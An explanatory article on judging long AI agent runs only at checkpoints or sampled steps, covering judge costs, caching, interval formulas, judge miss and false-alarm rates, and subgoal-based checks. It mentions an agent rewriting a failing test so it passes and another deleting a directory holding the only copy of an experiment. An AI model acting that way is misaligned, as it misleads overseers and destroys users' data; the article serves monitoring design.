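# Judging long AI agent runs only at checkpoints or sampled steps

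## What it means to judge an agent run, and why not every step is judged

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and a single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. People who build or deploy agents want to know whether those actions were sound, so they give a record of the run to a judge, which may be another language model, a smaller model trained to produce scores, or a person. Judging every action often costs too much, so many developers call the judge only at some points. The choice of points and the amount the judge reads at each affect what the verdicts can be used for.

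### A run of 40 steps

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, collected a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects. The attempts took 40 steps on average.

In an invented run of that length, a user reports that a calendar library shows events an hour late when the clocks change. In steps 1 to 9 the agent searches the code and reads files. At step 10 it writes a short script that reproduces the bug. At step 14 it edits a function that formats times, although the fault is in the function that stores time zones. In steps 15 to 29 it carries the wrong fix into other files. At step 30 an existing test fails, and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes. At step 40 it announces that it has finished, but the project's own tests then fail.

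A run is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations, which most papers call a trajectory. A step is one action and the observation it produces, such as the command that starts the tests and the tests' output. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) splits each step into the agent's thought, its action and the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, call one complete attempt an episode and use "horizon" only for the number of steps the task itself requires.

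*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the environment as a third element alongside actions and observations. Part of that state is the log of the run, which the agent can read in full. The agent can see the rest, such as the contents of a database, only through its tools. A judge that reads only the log is therefore missing the same information as the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge adds the most when it reads evidence the agent did not use.

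Forty steps is not especially long. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median run on a similar benchmark took 39 to 42 turns with the smaller version of one model and 70 to 74 with the larger. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, the runs in the dataset averaged 55 steps, and the longest had 149.

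A check is one call to the judge, during the run or after it. A checkpoint is a point in the run where a check is scheduled, and a segment is the stretch of steps between one check and the next. Checks after steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 divide the calendar run into four segments. The budget is the total number or cost of checks that the developer allows. The checking rate is the share of steps that the judge assesses, which can differ a lot from the share of steps at which a check occurs. If the judge assesses only steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, the checking rate is 10%. If it assesses all ten steps of each segment, the rate is 100%, still with four calls.

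### What a verdict is about

A verdict can concern a state or a step. The value of a state is the agent's expected eventual success from there. When a run can only succeed or fail, value is a probability, and anyone who has saved the state can estimate it by restarting the agent from it many times and counting the successes. Suppose the agent succeeds in six of ten restarts from the state after step 13, and in three of ten from the state after step 14. The estimated value has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3. One common measure of what step *t* contributed is this change in value:

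$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after step *t*. When we sum over the whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final result (1 or 0) minus the value at the start. This total is the gap between the actual result and what could have been expected at the start. Working out how much each step contributed to that gap is called credit assignment, and it gets harder the further the result is from the step.

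Training can do without this work. Outcome supervision gives the agent feedback only on the final result, so the calendar run gets a single zero after step 40. Process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. Chen and colleagues find that in both training and evaluation, a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent that fails at its first subgoal and one that fails at its ninth both score zero.

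A run can also end in a good result despite a bad step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-service desk where an agent can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The final reply is the same as in a properly handled case, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the two apart.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models read whole runs of ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and then score the actions in them. When one model, JEV, was asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when it was asked whether the action had helped. The first gap was small because the question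 about success has the same answer at every step once the judge can see how the run ended.

### Three uses of a verdict

Some judges assess steps while the agent is still working, and a bad verdict leads the system to stop the agent, undo the step or send a warning. Such a judge can see only what has happened so far. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, reproduces this situation by having a language model assess every one of the agent's model calls with only the information the agent had at that moment. If no check covers a faulty step, the agent builds on it, and when the step deleted data or sent money, the next check may come too late.

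Other developers want to measure how often an agent errs over many runs. No single verdict matters much for this purpose, and the judge can wait until a run is over. Skipping steps at random only makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but choosing them any other way can bias it if the skipped steps differ from the judged ones. For this reason, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities.

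The third use is training, in which the developer turns verdicts into rewards and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. A skipped step has no verdict of its own, so its reward or penalty depends on what other steps did. Pure outcome rewards are the extreme case because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they give every action in a run the same credit. In the calendar run, the useful script at step 10 gets the same low reward as the wrong edit at step 14.

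Liu and colleagues also show that scoring every action can improve training, depending on the question used to produce the scores. A small model trained on ALFWorld with outcome rewards alone completed 72.8% of its test tasks. It completed 82.9% when training added JEV's score for each action, based on whether the action had helped. With scores based on the question about success, it completed only 69.3%, worse than with no step scores. The queries cost between 22 and 30 dollars per training run. Judging every step can therefore be affordable when the records are small and a fast, cheap model can do the scoring, but it becomes difficult with long records and expensive judges.

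### What it costs to read a run

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Each time an agent chooses an action, it reads the whole record so far. The average coding run that Xiao and colleagues collected contained 48,400 tokens, more than half of them output from tools. Because the agent reread the earlier text at every step, it processed about 1.0 million tokens in total. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured eight models on the same benchmark and likewise found that the text models read accounts for most of the cost.

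A judge that rereads everything processes the agent's tokens a second time. Xiao and colleagues considered using a second model to trim the agent's record as it grows, rather than to judge it, and concluded that giving that model the full record at each step would double the token use.

The arithmetic is easy to do for a run of 100 steps in which each step adds 2,000 tokens. A judge that reads the full history after every step takes in 2,000 tokens at the first check, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. If it reads the full history after every tenth step, the total is 2,000 × (10 + 20 + … + 100), or 1.1 million. In general, for *n* steps of *c* tokens with a check every *k* steps, the judge reads

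$$\frac{c\,n\,(n+k)}{2k}$$

tokens. When the gap between checks is small compared with the run, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the bill, while doubling the gap roughly halves it.

A judge can also read each segment once and never go back. It then reads 200,000 tokens however the developer cuts the run: ten segments of ten steps, four of 25, or the whole run in one call at the end. (This leaves out the judge's instructions, which it needs again at every call.)

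Prompt caching, a discount on text that the provider's computers have already processed, changes these costs. OpenAI explains that the system saves the model's internal calculations for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for a growing record if the judge's question comes after the record. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for users of its Claude models, gives the current rates. Saving text costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a fortieth on the most capable one, Claude Fable 5.2. At Fable's prices (8 dollars per million input tokens, 10 to save them, 20 cents to reread them), the costs of the 100-step run are as follows.

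| What the judge reads | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history after every step | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $3.98 |
| Full history after every tenth step | 1.1 million | $8.80 | $2.18 |
| Each segment once | 0.2 million | $1.60 | $1.60 (nothing to reuse) |

Without caching, checking every step costs about nine times as much as checking every tenth step. With caching, it costs less than twice as much, or somewhat under four times as much if cached input is billed at the more common rate of a tenth of the normal price. A decision against judging every step is therefore worth recalculating if it was based on uncached prices.

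But the discount has limits. The judge cannot reuse the agent's saved text because the two have different instructions and tools, as Xiao and colleagues note of their own second model. Saved text also expires. By default, Anthropic keeps it for five minutes after its last use, while OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes. If ten steps of the agent's work take longer than the limit, the judge has nothing to reuse, and each check incurs the higher price of saving the entire history again. This brings the middle row of the table to 11 dollars. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of tokens in use, only the price of repeated text, as *FlowPlan* (2026) observes, so a very long record still fills the judge's context.

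Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the verdicts either. Fable's output costs 40 dollars per million tokens, so 100 verdicts of 500 tokens each add 2 dollars, and ten add 20 cents. When the judge is correcting a run, the agent may also have to wait for each verdict.

Reading each segment once requires the least reading of any plan in the table, but the judge misses faults that show up only when distant steps are compared. A judge that reads only steps 21 to 30 of the calendar run sees the agent rewrite a test, but not the edit at step 14 that made the test fail. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed the conversations of a deployed food-ordering agent and found that its built-in judge did better on faults visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on those that required comparing turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never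 ordered. This was partly because the scoring form had no category for such faults, which the judge's free-text notes often described anyway.

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues tried several of these plans in turn. They first asked their judge about every pairing of step and subgoal, which takes about 500 calls for an average run of 55 steps and nine subgoals, before any follow-up questions. They then moved to one call per step, with a reminder of earlier verdicts, and finally to a single call that covers the whole run and returns a verdict for each step. With the strongest judge, 305 runs cost about 250 dollars, or 82 cents each. The single call provides process supervision at a checking rate of 100%. Because it works only after the run has ended, it can be used for measurement and training but not to correct a run in progress.

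### How judges err

A judge can make two kinds of mistakes, and each needs its own rate. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. An item may be a step, a segment or a whole run, and the rates for one type of item do not carry over to another.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. If steps 14 and 30 of the calendar run are faulty and the other 38 are sound, a judge that accepts every step is right 95% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns about this problem and recommends separately measuring how often a judge accepts the agent's actual errors.

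A low miss rate is not enough on its own either. Mohammadi planted faults in 300 simulated customer-service runs and left another 100 clean. A judge with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged every clean one. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step caught 86% of the faulty runs and flagged none of the clean ones. The models were small and the faults artificial, so other judges may do better or worse, but evaluating any judge requires both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate.

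False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Mohammadi's better judge was tested on only 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would be faulty.

False alarms also add up over a run, which is a reason to check fewer steps even when money is no concern. Suppose a judge flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, over 40 checks, and 8% over four. If every alarm interrupts the agent, judging each step would disturb more than half of all faultless 40-step runs. A real judge's errors are probably not independent, and a check on ten steps may well raise more false alarms than a check on one, so the true gap is likely to be smaller.

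A judge's error rates also depend on the question it is asked. OSWorld-Pro scored judges out of 100, penalising both kinds of mistake. The best judge scored 94.3 on whether a step had completed a subgoal, close to the human reviewers' 97.6, but only 74.7 on whether a step had made progress, where the reviewers scored 94.1. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* argues that a judge's error rates can also change with the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another.

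### Four ways of choosing the steps

A developer who doesn't judge every step can choose which ones to judge in four basic ways. The first is to run the judge at a fixed interval, such as after every tenth step. The second is to run it at subgoal boundaries, where a subgoal is an intermediate result that the task requires or that usually precedes success, such as the script that reproduces the calendar bug. The third is to sample steps at random, with a known probability for each. The fourth is to run a check that needs little compute at every step, and call the judge when the check finds a possible problem, such as an edit to a test file.

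## Checking at fixed intervals: how far apart the checks should be

The simplest schedule calls the judge after every *k* steps. If the segment passes, the system saves the state. If it fails, the system goes back to the last saved state and the agent tries the segment again. Frequent checks cost money, but when checks are rare a single mistake can waste a lot of work. For correcting a run in progress, a short calculation gives the interval with the lowest total cost. (Training on the verdicts raises other questions about spacing.)

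### The interval law

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived this interval for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. Let *e* be the chance that a step goes wrong and *c* the resources a check uses, measured in steps, so a check with *c* = 4 uses as much as four steps of the agent's work. The derivation assumes that errors are independent, that one wrong step spoils the rest of the segment, that the check is always right, and that going back undoes everything the agent did in the segment.

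A segment then passes with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. The average number of attempts until one passes is the inverse of that probability, just as rolling a six takes six attempts on average. Each attempt costs *k* steps plus the check, and a run of *n* steps has *n*/*k* segments, so the expected cost of the run is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-e)^{-k}$$

The best *k* is easiest to find from the logarithm of the cost per step, which is ln(1 + *c*/*k*) + *bk*, where *b* = −ln(1 − *e*). The first term shrinks as each check covers more steps, and the second grows as more segments fail. Their sum is lowest where *k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/*b*, which gives

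$$k^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \tfrac{4c}{b}} - c\right)$$

When errors are rare and checks take few resources, the interval should be roughly √(*c*/*e*). If each check takes four times the resources, the interval should double. It should also double if the agent makes errors a quarter as often.

If the error rate is 5% and a check takes as much work as four steps, the best interval is 7.05 steps. The work required for a 40-step run is as follows.

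| Steps between checks | Chance that a full segment passes | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 211 |
| 4 | 81% | 98 |
| 7 (the last segment has 5) | 70% | 90 |
| 10 | 60% | 94 |
| 20 | 36% | 134 |
| 40 | 13% | 342 |

Any interval from 5 to 10 steps takes at most 4% more work than the best one, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. The square-root shortcut gives 8.9 steps here, which is within that range. It does worse when each check takes more work. At *c* = 16, it gives 18 steps when the best interval is 11, and the run takes about 10% more work. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full formula unless both *e* and *c* × *e* are small.

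Engineers have long used square-root rules like this to decide how often a long computation should save its state. The classic version, due to J. W. Young, is √(2*c*/*e*). It applies to crashes, which are obvious at once and waste half a segment on average. An agent's mistake is more like the silent data corruption that Aupy, Benoit and colleagues studied in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). Nobody notices it until the next check, so the computer has to redo the whole segment and the formula becomes √(*c*/*e*). Aupy and colleagues also point out that if an error surfaces only after a delay and memory holds just a few saved states, it may be older than all of them. A system that keeps only its latest accepted state has the same problem whenever the judge misses a fault.

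### The test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The task was a chain of 16 calculations, each multiplying a number by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the last 16 digits. Astra got 4.9% of the steps wrong in a calibration set. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly.

The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps and used a formula to predict the best interval for each case. The formula gives 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps. Among the intervals that divide 16 evenly, it predicts the lowest overhead at 4, 8 and 16 steps, and the measured overhead was lowest at the same three intervals. The match for checks equivalent to 16 steps is weak evidence, however, because the formula puts the overhead of checking every 8 and every 16 steps within 1% of each other.

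They then ran a trial on 100 new chains, counting each check as 0.874 steps, the equivalent of a yes-or-no verdict from Astra itself. The alternatives included no checks, voting among repeated attempts, checking every step, and going back after a failed segment. Using a rule fixed in advance, they selected the policy predicted to use the fewest steps among those predicted to fail on no more than 10% of chains, which was a check every four steps. It used 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast (the 95% interval was 24.1 to 26.4), and only one chain failed. No other policy that met the 10% target used fewer steps.

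In both experiments, a program checked each segment perfectly by combining the segment's constants into a single calculation and comparing the result with Astra's. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic of retrying but provide little evidence about judges, because a program that can check this task perfectly can also do it, and most agent tasks have no such program.

### Errors that cluster, actions that last and judges that miss

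Even in these chains, error rates varied sharply from one state to another. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula still gives limits if the chance of an error stays between two bounds, whatever has happened so far. The expected work per step of progress then lies between the formula's values for those bounds. With *c* = 4, seven-step segments and error rates between 2% and 10%, each step of progress takes between 1.8 and 3.3 steps of work on average.

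Errors also come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which people had marked the mistakes. In computer-use tasks, 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. In software engineering, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Only the lower rate belongs in the formula, because after the first wrong step the agent has to redo the segment anyway. If the two computer-use rates held throughout a run, about 11% of all steps would be wrong. With *c* = 4 again, a developer who entered 11% instead of 5.3% would check every four steps, when checking every seven would be more efficient.

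Retries are a bigger problem. The formula treats each retry as a fresh chance, but an agent that failed because of a bad plan may follow it again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, it attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the restored agent would repeat. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent this by restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. But a record full of mistakes can cause more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld resemble errors caused by earlier errors. Giving the agent a short note on what went wrong is probably safer than showing it the full failed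 attempt.

Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Redoing every flawed segment therefore wastes some work, which is a reason to space the checks somewhat further apart.

Some actions cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a system can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point but can restore the outside world only in part. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent deleted the largest directory it could find because the disk was full. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run passed its final test. Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also do further damage, because the agent may repeat a payment it has already made. The judge therefore has to see irreversible actions before the agent carries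 them out.

Real judges also often miss the first mistake. The best of six leading models in that study found it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The judge's task is easier when the agent goes back to a saved state, because the judge only has to notice that something in the segment is wrong. But none of the six could reliably tell failed runs from successful ones either. Some flagged too many successful runs, and others missed real failures.

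A false alarm leads to an extra attempt. A miss is worse, because the system saves a faulty state and the agent builds on it. Suppose the 40-step run from the earlier example has an error rate of 5%, a check every seven steps, and a judge that misses 30% of faulty segments and rejects 5% of sound ones. If no later check catches what an earlier one missed, 52% of completed runs contain a fault. Checking every step with the same judge only lowers this to 48%, since each segment has fewer chances to go wrong but there are many more segments. Whether the result is sound therefore depends mainly on the judge's miss rate rather than on the interval, which mainly affects how much work a run takes.

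Checking each step individually can reduce the total work and allow checks on whole segments to be farther apart. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a check on a single step takes as much work as 0.2 steps, misses 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, while a perfect check on a segment takes as much work as two steps. With an error rate of 5%, the perfect check alone works best about every five steps, and each step of progress takes 1.81 steps of work. If the single-step check also runs at every step, the perfect check can run every 51 steps, and the work per step of progress falls to 1.41 steps.

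### A judge that has to read the segment

So far a check has cost the same however long the segment is. That suits a test suite that examines only the final state, but not a language model that reads every step. If the cost is purely proportional, at *v* for each step, an attempt at a segment costs *k*(1 + *v*), and each step of progress costs

$$(1+v)\,(1-e)^{-k}$$

This only rises with *k*, so the best interval is one step. Longer segments save no reading and just mean more work to redo.

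Most judges also have a fixed overhead for their instructions, the task description and the verdict. Zhao and colleagues show that the interval law still holds with *f*/(1 + *v*) in place of *c*, where *f* is this overhead. Suppose checking a seven-step segment takes as much as four agent steps, with 1.2 fixed (*f*) and 0.4 for reading each step (*v*). The best interval is then about four steps, not seven. A developer who enters the total for a check as *c* will therefore check too rarely.

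By contrast, a judge that rereads the whole history should space its checks further apart as the history grows, unless caching makes the old text very cheap to reread. Late in a run, a longer interval adds little to the price of each check and avoids many rereadings.

### Checking intervals in mathematical reasoning

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the interval between checks in a related setting. A model writes many solutions to a maths problem at once, and scores from a verifier, a second model trained to score partial solutions, determine which ones continue. The system drops weak solutions and never goes back to an earlier state. In standard beam search, the verifier scores the solutions after every step (here, a paragraph), while in best-of-N sampling it scores only finished ones.

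Their method, VG-Search, covers the range between the two. After each scoring round, it keeps the best candidates, extends each by *g* − 1 steps, generates several versions of the next step, and scores again. The researchers tried values of *g* from 1 to 4.

The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with a check every three steps on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached about 88% accuracy with roughly a quarter of the computation needed to reach 87.5% when checking every step. A smaller maths model did best with a check every two steps and got worse at four. Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special maths training, needed a check at every step. This fits the interval law, in which agents that make fewer errors can go longer between checks. Using the saved computation for a better verifier also helped. With enough computation, a large verifier at every second step beat a small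 one at every step.

The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Among the MATH problems, harder ones needed denser checks. But on AIME, a harder contest, sparser checking tended to work better for every model once the budget was large enough. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that wider exploration may help more on AIME problems, or that the verifier's scores may be less useful there.

They also chose *g* separately for each difficulty level and budget, tuning it on 250 other problems. With 64 solutions per problem, one version of this method used 54% less computation than beam search and raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.6%. Most of the saving came from not extending weak candidates, not from calling the verifier less often. A developer who runs one agent at a time has no such candidates to drop, so shouldn't expect a similar saving.

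*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) presents GRACE, a theory of how far apart checks should be. Checking more often selects better solutions but leaves less compute for generating them. GRACE estimates how hard a problem is and then picks the interval. It scored 78.5% on MATH-500, compared with 76.1% for the best fixed interval with the same amount of compute.

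The theory is less convincing. Krasniqi and colleagues write that checking every step works best on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large. In their results with 32 candidates, it scored higher than a single final check on hard problems (63.1% to 55.4%) but lower on easy ones (87.4% to 89.7%). They also define difficulty as the chance that a solution is correct, but then treat higher values as harder. Chen, Lu and colleagues found instead that larger budgets favoured sparser checks. Except on AIME, both sets of results support denser checking on harder problems, but they don't support a general rule about budgets.

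### When a person does the checking

Checks by a person take a lot of time and attention. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise existing agents. The participants mostly confirmed the work only at the end, and seven of them disliked this. When a result was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

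The researchers built a model of the time this takes. As in the interval law, a mistake spoils every later step until someone corrects it. But here the agent keeps the correct steps before the mistake and redoes only the rest, although the person has to spend time finding the mistake. For each pair of consecutive checks, the model averages the time over every place the first mistake could occur. It then works backwards from a compulsory final check to find the schedule with the shortest expected time. Each step can have its own error rate and time requirements.

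In the main study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the assumed accuracy per step was 87.5%, 91% and 93%. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds with confirmation only at the end to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each confirmation took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the latest steps.

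Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained a planted mistake. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and extra checks on those runs only add time, so the saving in everyday use would probably be smaller than 13.54%.

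Zhou and colleagues compared the calculated schedule with other intermediate schedules only in simulation, not with participants. They placed checks at random and varied the expected number. Tasks took longer with very few or very many checks, and the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. Choosing a sensible number of checks mattered more than their exact placement.

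They also simulated how the schedule changes with the agent's reliability, in a 16-step task where a confirmation takes as long as a step. When accuracy per step was 70% or lower, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. The interval law gives similar results, with a check every 1.2 steps at 70% and every 9.5 steps at 99%. When four neighbouring steps were less reliable than the others, the model placed more of its checks among them. When confirmations became slower towards the end, it spaced the later checks further apart.

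A fixed interval can't adapt in this way. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) measured the loss using a small model that operates a computer and a stronger one that checks its work and takes over when needed. It tested checks every three, five and seven steps. The best of these completed 55.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 52.5% on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. When small monitors instead called the stronger model at apparent milestones or when the agent seemed stuck, completion rates rose to 58.2% and 58.8%, and each task cost less. The gap was wider on WebArena, probably because runs there last only about ten steps, so a fixed check can easily fall before a milestone or well after it. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) similarly uses a score for the proposed action to decide when to look closer.

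## Checking at subgoal boundaries

A check at a subgoal boundary, unlike one at a fixed interval, happens when the agent should have produced something definite. The developer therefore has to know where the boundaries are. A benchmark's designers can write them down in advance, a model can derive them from the instruction, or software can detect them while the agent works.

### Boundaries written by people

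*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) uses 12 office tasks, each with two versions and a list of checkpoints. A program checks the files and messages the agent has produced and marks each checkpoint as pass or fail. It might test whether a file is in the right folder with the right columns, or whether its totals match a recalculation. A task counts as solved only if every checkpoint passes.

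*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) does something similar for assistants that use software tools. In one of its 1,032 scenarios, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are that the settings database shows the service is on, the agent looks up the contact, the agent then calls the tool that sends messages, and the message database contains the right text and number. A program scores the similarity between every turn and every milestone from 0 to 1, then finds the best overall match that respects the required order. *ToolSandbox* also defines "minefields", events that must never happen. Any match with a minefield reduces the score of the whole run to zero.

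Two of those four milestones are state changes that appear in the environment's output. A person still has to write the condition for each one, but a program can then check it after every step using almost no compute. The same check can also determine when to call a judge that needs more compute.

Many developers have no access to the environment's databases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each subgoal as a sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language model reads the conversation log and answers yes or no for each sentence several times, and the majority answer is used. This works for almost any agent, but the model can only confirm what the log contains.

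### Checklists generated from the instruction

Writing subgoals by hand for every new request is impractical. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to write a checklist from the user's instruction and then score a web agent's actions against it. The checklists are deliberately coarse. For example, applying filter A and applying filter B become a single item, "filtering", so that the agent can apply them in either order.

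The judge sees the checklist, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. It writes some feedback and then answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each item. The score for an action *a* on page *o* is the average over the *L* items, with half credit for work in progress:

$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

If the judge is certain that two of five items are complete and one is in progress, the score is 0.5.

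Kim and colleagues tested judges by having them rank an expert's action against four alternatives. A judge scores 100 if it always ranks the expert's action first and 50 if it always ranks it second. On tasks from WebArena, a checklist raised GPT-4o's score from 59.2 to 69.7 and GPT-4o-mini's from 34.4 to 60.0, but slightly lowered Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's, from 54.6 to 52.3. Kim and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.8. All the judges in this test received reference checklists, so the test didn't measure how much a wrong or missing item would lower the scores.

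A judge that uses a checklist can still run at every step. Web-Shepherd does, because its scores help the agent choose among actions. A developer who wants fewer calls could run the judge only when a checklist item appears to be complete. In Kim and colleagues' training data, hard tasks took about 20 steps and had four or five items, so the judge would run every four or five steps.

### Stages detected during the run

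*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places its checks at subgoal boundaries. Before the run, a language model reads the task and the list of available tools and drafts roughly six candidate plans. A program discards any plan that uses a nonexistent tool or has circular dependencies. It then keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the remaining plans and records which ones must come before others.

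During the run, the program compares each finished action with the milestones whose prerequisites are complete. If the tool call and the resulting change of state match one, the judge assesses that stage. It reads everything, including failed attempts, since the last milestone that all routes to this one must pass through. It scores up to seven qualities, such as progress, safety and efficiency, from 0 to 1 and cites the steps that support each score. By default, the judge is a set of rules. A language model takes over when the previous stage scored badly or the verdict was uncertain, and the judge uses a specialised prompt to examine the weakest qualities. The number of language model calls equalled 7–10% of the agent's steps on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, and 18–21% on ToolSandbox.

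The generated milestones were fairly close to those the ToolSandbox experts had written. About 84% of the generated tool operations also appeared in the experts' versions, and the generated milestones covered 82% of the experts' operations. They did less well on forbidden actions, missing a quarter of those the experts had listed.

If checks happen only when a subgoal is completed, an agent that gets stuck never reaches the next one. In the runs that Wang and colleagues collected for OSWorld-Pro, agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed and 18.8 on subgoals that turned out to be impossible. DynSTEER therefore also stops a run after 16 observations without progress. Any schedule based on subgoal boundaries needs a similar maximum interval between checks.

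DynSTEER also stops a run after a forbidden action or a very low stage score. Applied to recorded runs, the three rules would have saved 17.7% of steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro, although only 39 coding tasks were usable. Some of these savings come from stopping runs that went on to succeed. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent called the wrong tool and retried several times before it set a reminder correctly. The run received full marks on ToolSandbox, but one stage scored 0.27, low enough to trigger a stop.

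### Step verdicts and subgoal verdicts in OSWorld-Pro

One might expect a judge to be more reliable about a whole subgoal than about a single click. OSWorld-Pro allows a comparison, because Wang and colleagues have labels for both. A language model divided 305 computer tasks into subgoals, and people corrected the lists, which ended up with 2,814 entries. Annotators then answered four questions about every step, in a fixed order:

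- Which subgoal did the step target?
- Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
- Did the step make observable progress towards it?
- Did the step complete it for the first time?

If a subgoal wasn't feasible, the last two answers had to be no. When an agent clicks the "New Slide" button, it targets the subgoal of adding a slide, but the click completes that subgoal only if the slide then exists. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, which gives a human score to compare with the judge's.

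| What the judge had to determine | Best model judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Step: subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: progressed | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: completed | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Step: average of the four | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoal: completed by the end of the run | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task: share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The step scores give equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases, even when one is rare. The subgoal score is the percentage of correct verdicts, and the task score is 100 minus the average error in percentage points.

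When judging completion, the judge did about as well per step (94.3) as per subgoal (94.1). Its average across all step-level questions was lower, at 82.0, because that average includes questions about feasibility and progress, which have no counterpart at the subgoal level. Reliability depended on the question, not the size of the unit. People also agreed less with one another about feasibility and progress. If a step adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a careful judge could argue either way about whether it made progress.

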